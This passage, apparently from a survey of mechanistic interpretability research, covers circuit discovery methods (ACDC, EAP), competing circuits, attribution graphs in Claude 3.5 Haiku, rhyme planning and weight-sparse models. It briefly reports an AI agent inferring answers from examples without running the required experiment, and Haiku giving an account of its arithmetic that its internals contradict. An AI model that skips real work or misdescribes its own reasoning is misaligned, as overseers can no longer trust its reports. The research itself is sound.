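| Single-letter | One fixed letter, whatever the answer | Can't choose alone, but might in combination |
| Amplification | The last few tokens | Strengthens an answer already present |

The correct-letter heads interested the team most. These heads attend to the labels themselves. A mechanism more like an induction head would copy each label onto the answer that follows it, then find the right answer and read off its label. Because a label comes before its own answer, nothing stored there can indicate whether that answer is right, so the last token has probably received this information already. Patching pointed to head 18 of layer 24, which attends from the last token to the text of the right answer and shapes the queries of the correct-letter heads. The team calls heads of this kind content gatherers, and presents the full route from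 them to the output as a hypothesis.

### What happened when the labels changed

The team also studied what determines where the correct-letter heads attend. They subtracted the average query and key, then searched for the directions in which the remaining vectors varied most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variance, and restricting the heads' attention to those three did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. The keys of the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query usually pointed towards the corner for the right answer. Four points always fit into three dimensions, so three is about the number of directions one would expect if the heads only have to tell four labels apart.

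Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the directions represent "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work whatever the labels are called.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
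| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads didn't seem to help |

When the labels were random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which weakened the match. The directions therefore seem to mix a general sense of position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. The team wrote the heads' procedure as a short program with variables such as the number of the correct item, but warned that these names are only approximately right. A researcher couldn't learn from the program how the heads behave when the labels are 1, 2, C and D.

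At least the heads closest to the output were no harder to find in the larger model, but they were difficult to describe. One description fitted every ordinary question, but relabelling the answers showed that it was partly wrong.

### Layers that make up for one another

When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 parts one at a time, the two with the largest direct contributions changed the final scores much less than expected. They suspected that later parts of the model reduce scores that are too high. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, report a similar effect, in which late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely token.

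They also found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate. Backup heads do this in GPT-2 small, but here the compensation happens between whole layers, so a researcher who ablates a layer instead of a head can still underestimate its importance. The compensation occurred in models trained without any form of dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed might be the cause, can't be the only one. Ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which should make it easier to find where the compensation comes from.

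### Automating the search

Researchers have had more success automating the search for circuits than automating the work of explaining them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a procedure that treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output.

1. The researcher chooses prompts that show the behaviour, altered prompts that don't, and a threshold $\tau$.
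2. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, the program takes one connection at a time and replaces what passes along it with the value from the altered prompt.
3. If the model's predictions hardly change, the program deletes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.
4. The connections that remain at the end are the circuit.

Let $D(C)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the full model's predictions and those it makes when only the connections in $C$ carry their normal values. ACDC deletes connection $e$ if

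$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau$$

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely.

The paper reports that ACDC recovered most of the circuit that earlier work had found by hand, and all of it in toy models when the values carried by deleted connections were set to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering the complete circuits for name completion and for judging which of two numbers is greater, which is more than the original paper claims.

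ACDC needs at least one patched run per connection. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections, counting the inputs to each head's query, key and value separately. By the same count, a model with Chinchilla's 80 layers of 64 heads would have about 40 million. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass in total. It then keeps the connections with the highest scores.

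The estimates can be poor. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement that averages gradients over several points between the normal and altered inputs. The comparison used a copying task and models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the same number of connections, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to keep at least half of the accuracy. It scores each connection separately, so the ones it keeps may not form a working route.

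EAP-IG does much better on *MIB* (2025), a public benchmark with a leaderboard for methods that locate circuits. A version called EAP-IG-inputs had the best average in the original comparison. The benchmark measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, so a method's score doesn't depend only on its smallest circuits. In a shared task on the benchmark later in 2025, the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out parts whose contributions were unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

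These methods all return a list of connections. The list might show that head 5.5 feeds the query of a later head, but not what information head 5.5 sends or why the later head needs it. A good score also doesn't establish that the list is the only one that would work.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a circuit stays the same when only an unimportant detail of the prompts changes. In their task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training data. A fifth mixed the bands in their natural proportions. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each combination of five models, five conditions and three draws of words.

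The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, meaning the connections they share as a fraction of all the connections in either.

| Circuits compared | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m | Pythia-1.4b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same band, different draws | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Different bands | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The gap between the rows is small but statistically reliable. In these three models, the circuits for rare words were larger, so a researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

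Tests of what the circuits do gave no reliable support for that conclusion. The team started with the connections common to all five conditions (the common core) and added those found in only one band. These additions improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In the four largest models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99% of the difference in accuracy between the common core and the full circuit. In those models, pasting the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another changed the answer as expected at least 94% of the time. In the smallest model, it did so only about 47% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

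Even circuits from the same band differed. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three draws, yet each circuit did almost as well on the other draws' prompts as on its own. That model's circuits for rare words scored 92.1% on common words, but its circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rare words. The team attributes the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others.

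Negative results like these could mean that the tests can't detect real differences. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

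The team calls the pattern in the copying task "phantom specialization". When a model has several adequate routes, ACDC has to delete some of them, and a slight change in the prompts can change which ones remain. The team found a similar mismatch between structure and function in a second task, making a verb agree with its subject. They didn't test whether models specialise at particular token positions or in the features inside a head, so finer differences may exist.

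### Keeping whole parts or single connections

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves working. A node-level test leaves all of a part's outgoing connections working normally if the circuit includes any of them, while an edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core of connections common to all five conditions. Depending on the model, accuracy with this core was 51–99% at node level and 12–62% at edge level. The largest difference, 85 percentage points, was in Pythia-1.4b. A researcher who used only the node-level test would have thought the core nearly sufficient, although it depended on connections that ACDC had deleted. The full circuits, by contrast, kept most of the models' accuracy at edge level.

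However, Miller and colleagues found that testing single connections raised the score of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, perhaps because some of the omitted connections work against the right name. They measured the logit difference rather than accuracy, which may also explain part of the contrast.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for alternative circuits, which ACDC isn't designed to do. Their method uses gradients to decide which connections to switch on, and penalises any connection that an earlier circuit used.

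For name completion in GPT-2, the search found one circuit of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. Each preferred the right name on every test prompt, even with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

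They also got different circuits from ACDC by changing the order in which it visits the heads within a layer. This order is arbitrary, but at one threshold the circuits shared only 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task operate at the same time in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their ablations make this less clear. Removing either circuit from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. If the circuits were independent, the model should have kept working after losing one. The 96 shared connections may be essential to both circuits, or the rest of the damaged network may have interfered with the remaining circuit.

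They also found a circuit with only three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. The circuit probably works because the head, with no input to its queries or keys, attends to all positions about equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to "Mary". If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take, and its accuracy is weak evidence about how the model completes names.

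When the researchers banned all three connections, the search could no longer find good circuits for the mixed prompts. It still found them for ABBA and BABA sentences separately, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that no single connection is necessary. But each separate task is also easier. In an ABBA sentence the correct name always comes first, so a circuit could choose it by position without detecting which name is repeated.

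### Counting every explanation of a toy network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that performed the task perfectly. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all consistent with the neurons' activity, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

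Starting from an algorithm didn't settle which one the network uses to compute XOR. The researchers proposed two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the usual test of causal abstraction, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn vast numbers of tasks, so the toy networks may exaggerate the problem of competing explanations for them. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

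Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. The existing tests are too weak for someone who wants to know which algorithm the model runs. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest returning to a stricter form of causal abstraction, which would also have to account for the parts of the network that an explanation omits.

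### Does sharing keys and values concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that how spread out a model's circuits are depends more on the design of its attention layers than on its size. Researchers commonly assume that circuits spread out as models grow. In ordinary attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values, while in grouped-query attention, several heads compute separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

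Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads he had to ablate in each model to cause 80% of the possible damage, with each family listed from smallest to largest.

| Task | Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
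| Copying after a repeated token | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the copying task even before ablation. For factual recall, the text reports eight ablations for the smallest Qwen model, but the table lists one. Venkatesh reports that factual recall in the two larger Qwen models depends on a single bottleneck in the first layer. Ablating all the attention heads in that layer reduced accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 92.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 36.4% in the smallest.

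The comparison in the table is uneven because ablating one shared set of values in these Qwen models disables six or seven heads at once (half a layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model), while a Pythia ablation disables one. The bottleneck is also in the same layer for names and facts in both larger models. Disabling so much of the first attention layer might disrupt nearly everything a model does, in which case the ablation wouldn't locate a circuit for either task. Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers as a control and found no such damage, but that doesn't rule out general damage from ablating the first layer.

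The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and, for the factual questions, prompt format. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouping, could isolate the effect of attention. The Pythia results alone are more informative about scale. The number of heads needed for names and for shared facts didn't rise steadily with model size, although the copying circuit became slightly more spread out.

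### AI agents as circuit analysts

Once researchers have a circuit, they still have to work out what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used language models to do this. Their system, HyVE, examines one part of a circuit at a time. It looks at the part's activity, proposes a role for it, and writes and runs code for an experiment such as activation patching. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to a limit of three attempts per part.

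The main test used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct explanations were available. The circuits were simple, averaging about two parts each.

| Model running HyVE | Right category for a part | Quality of descriptions (0–1) | Right account of the whole task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
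| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column is the easiest test because there were only five categories. In a sample that people checked, the three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they failed more often at testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but much of its code didn't run. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Without HyVE's fixed steps, an agent may skip the experiment. Claude Code, a general programming agent, ran a causal test in only 15 of 31 tasks, and in four tasks it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model.

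Khan and colleagues also tested automated descriptions on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had described the small circuits best, got seven wrong, often because it mistook parts whose activity only correlated with the answer for causes of it.

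The researchers left name completion out of their benchmark because a language model might remember the published roles of the heads in that circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which describes a similar system, found that memorisation can distort comparisons with published explanations. This makes agents hardest to assess on the most thoroughly studied circuits. A new circuit in a large model has no published explanation to compare against, so a person would have to check the agent's experiments.

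## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: features within single prompts

The heads, MLPs and neurons in a circuit are units that the network's designers defined. In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two companion papers that use features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. Features are finer units than heads, and Haiku is far more capable than GPT-2 small, but each explanation covers only a single prompt.

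### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues accept that earlier studies found interesting roles for attention heads and MLPs in specific behaviours, but they object that such large parts play many unrelated roles across different kinds of text, so a label that fits one task may be wrong for the next. Neurons are much smaller but have the same problem.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons. A network with two neurons can represent three features by giving each a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the network can discard by setting negative values to zero. When two features are active together, each gives a reading of only 0.5, so the scheme works best if features are seldom active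 at the same time. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the features. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. A training penalty keeps the number of active features low. Many of the features respond to something a person can name, such as a particular city.

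A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how an MLP computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), point out that a feature typically combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back through an MLP can produce a circuit too large to study. They use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace effects directly from one feature to another.

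### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's method has eight steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute it for the model's MLPs.
3. Run the original model on one prompt, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they take.
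4. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's.
5. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the answer.
6. Prune the features and connections that matter least.
7. Group features with similar roles by hand.
8. Change the groups' activity in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

In the first step, if $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of that layer's features are

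$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output, plus the penalty for active features. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 AI chip.

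Cross-layer transcoders let features write to several layers because models often strengthen the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but can hide real steps. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the merged graph leaves out.

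Steps 3 and 4 ensure that the substitute model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, so this agreement is not evidence that the two models work the same way. A harder test leaves out the error terms and lets attention run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on a smaller, 18-layer research model, using prompts that it completed correctly but without high confidence. The best transcoder version predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time.

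With attention and rescaling frozen, the effects in step 5 are linear. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming connections. Even a short prompt can have millions of these. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, but a pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

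Researchers then group the features that play the same role on that prompt. When the model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" as "NDAG", for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one group. They tried to automate this step but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed.

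### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate a group of features that respond to Texas-related topics. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which raises the scores of many capitals. The two groups together raise the score of "Austin", partly by activating "say Austin" features, which promote that word in particular. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas.

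Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by pushing groups of features to negative values in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group also shut down the Texas group, and the model's top answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model answer with words that aren't capitals.

In a more demanding test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, which they had found with a different prompt. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, its answer should change to match the new place. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and the strength of the inserted features relative to their normal activity.

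| Features replacing Texas | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Inserting only the California features isolates the middle step, which pasting in the whole residual stream from a prompt about Oakland could not do.

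Still, the high strengths in the last three rows are a reason for caution. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states fit the mechanism less naturally. Ameisen and colleagues say that they choose strengths by trial and error, and that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change an answer. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. Some of the confirmations are also nearly automatic, because the experiments keep attention frozen, so a feature's effect on its immediate neighbours almost has to match the graph. Effects further along, especially changes in the model's answer, are better evidence.

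### Recall and addition at the level of features

Two of the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* cover behaviours that other researchers had explained with different units. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph of the 18-layer model has two largely separate paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of many sports, while the other starts at the name and raises the score of basketball in particular. This fits the account by Chughtai and colleagues, in which heads and MLPs each supply part of the evidence for an answer.

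The graph shows much less clearly how the model recognises the name, a step that Nanda and colleagues could not explain with neurons. Many features contribute at the token "Jordan", including features for other celebrities and some with several unrelated meanings. One of these responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Using these finer units instead of neurons didn't reduce the lookup to a short series of readable steps.

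For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one group of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit. A feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Combined with the estimate that the sum is near 92, this gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the same tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

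When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph instead shows Haiku combining many rules of thumb, with almost no feature representing the full answer until the last few layers. This also differs from the modular addition model studied by Nanda and colleagues, which used one formula for every input.

Although each graph covers one prompt, its features can be active in many others. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in lists of academic references. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

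Arithmetic also lets researchers check their labels, because they can record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features before they ran this check. For example, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect mislabelling to be worse for features related to refusing harmful requests, where no complete list of inputs exists.

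### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this share hard to measure. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in these cases the researchers believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Part of what the graphs leave unexplained is in the error terms, which have effects in the graph but no inputs and no interpretation. Haiku's transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best one on the 18-layer model. Errors in the activations can matter more once they spread through the network. In one unpruned graph for the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% came from error terms. When a user asked Haiku for malicious software in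 garbled spelling, almost every node at the garbled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The substitute may also produce the right activations by the wrong mechanism. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. But when the team perturbed both the 18-layer model and its substitute, the two models responded fairly similarly one layer later and diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

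Features can also be too fine-grained. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature that promotes the word does so only in some contexts. Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. Smaller ones would give more general features but capture less of the model's computation. Grouping features by hand gives a more useful level of detail, but it takes a lot of work and makes prompts harder to compare, since each one may activate different members of a group.

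A feature can also matter by being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and it answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because features for familiar people suppress those features. An ordinary graph includes only active features, so the researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

The largest gap is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. They include the information that heads move, but don't explain why heads attend to particular tokens. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". A head-level explanation can show that an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", while Haiku's graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the output. Ameisen and colleagues concede that in this respect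 the graphs are a step backwards from previous methods.

The graph is also incomplete for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. It traces Haiku's choice of (B), the label for 1945, to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right answer. The team searched separately and found three features that mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these affect the model's choice. Lieberum and colleagues had already explained more of this step by studying attention heads in Chinchilla.

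Ameisen and colleagues suggest including attention by dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. A score is the product of a query and a key, so this division is exact in principle, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads, so explaining them one at a time could mislead. Ameisen and colleagues propose training interpretable replacements for attention layers, as they had done for MLPs.

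### Testing whether models plan their rhymes

The Anthropic result that other researchers have tested most directly concerns rhyme. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline token, before the second line began. This suggests that Haiku considered possible rhymes before writing the line, rather than looking for one only at the end.

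Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the ending to "a powerful habit", so these features influenced the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the team inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, inserting "green" worked only at the newline. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

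This evidence comes close to the standard for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). The paper requires that a model represent a future token at an earlier position, and that this representation influence all the tokens leading up to that future token. Storing only the sound to rhyme with wouldn't be enough.

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's internals, so they have had to test other models. Anthropic released open-source tools for building attribution graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues worked with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind to publish replications and extensions of the method.

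Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning, though weaker, even in the smallest models they tested. They steered each model by adding the average difference between its activations on prompts with different rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that steering rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

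They also tested whether the words the steered model wrote before its new rhyme led towards that rhyme. When they gave those words to the same model without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test used only poems that the models had rhymed successfully. Even so, it suggests that a planned rhyme doesn't influence the intermediate words in Qwen3 as strongly as Lindsey and colleagues reported in Haiku.

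In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used simpler tools to compare 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyming word from the residual stream. In the largest model of each family, the newline held clearly more information about the coming rhyme than the first token of the next line did.

They then checked whether the models use that information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "a sudden sense of fright" in one prompt and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. They pasted activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, either at the last word or at the newline, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching all layers at once, over five such pairs with 20 samples each.

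| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the newline. The others kept using the last word of the first line, although their newlines also held information about the rhyme. A researcher who used only the classifiers would have found signs of planning in all three families. Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen3 could still be consistent with this if the features they steered acted at the last word.

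Patching one layer at a time showed that the information moves to the newline around layer 30 of Gemma's 62. Ma and Rui traced the move to five heads in layers 28 and 30. No single head had a measurable effect, and the three that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect together. Patching in what all five heads carry from the last word redirected 57% of the rhymes, close to the 63% from replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. Adding more heads didn't help, and patching MLPs had no effect. Haiku's graph couldn't have identified such heads because it treats attention as fixed.

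This is only a partial replication. The five pairs leave wide margins of error, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78% for the best layer. The patching experiment also counts any word with the right sound, so it shows that Gemma uses a stored rhyme at the newline, but not that the model has already chosen "appear" or builds the line towards it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the Haiku experiments more closely, using open cross-layer transcoders on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It found no planned word at the newline, and interventions there had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 generated lines. These models seem to choose the rhyme only when they reach it. As in Haiku, steering worked at only one position in each case, but that was the position where adding any direction had the most effect. This makes the newline-only steering result in Haiku's carrot poem weaker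 evidence of a plan than it first appeared.

According to the paper, Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models studied in it and may plan where they don't. The paper's transcoders may also have missed plans stored in a more abstract form. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could look for planned words in Gemma-3 27B, where they already know which heads bring the rhyme to the newline, and test whether changing a planned word alters the middle of the line.

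## Training models so that their circuits are small

Anthropic's researchers explained an existing model by replacing part of it with something more readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new models whose own parts are easier to read. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The resulting circuits consist of individual neurons and channels, where a channel is one number in the residual stream or in a head's query, key or value.

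### Training with few weights, then pruning

After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The team also allowed only a quarter of the values to be nonzero at each point where a part of the model reads or writes. One table, which scores the next token from the current token alone, stayed dense so that the sparse weights would not have to store common token pairs. Most of the models had eight layers, and all were trained on Python code written by larger language models.

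The team then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node gets an on–off switch, and gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

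The same switches apply to every prompt and token position, so a circuit covers a whole task, while each of Anthropic's attribution graphs covers one prompt. The procedure also rescales the pruned model's final scores, though the team isn't sure this is justified in general.

### Closing a string, channel by channel

Python programmers can put a string between single or double quotation marks. In the team's prompts, the string opens with `("` or `('`, each of which is one token, and the model must close it with `")` or `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

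1. In the first layer, an MLP neuron responds positively to both opening tokens. Its signal, in channel 985, marks where a string opened.
2. A second neuron in the same MLP responds positively to `("` and negatively to `('`. Its signal, in channel 460, records the type of mark.
3. A head in layer 10 reads the first signal into one channel of its key and the second into one channel of its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening token and copies the type of mark. A positive output raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

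If $d_j$ and $s_j$ are the two signals at position $j$ and $q$ is the constant query, the head's output is, apart from scaling,

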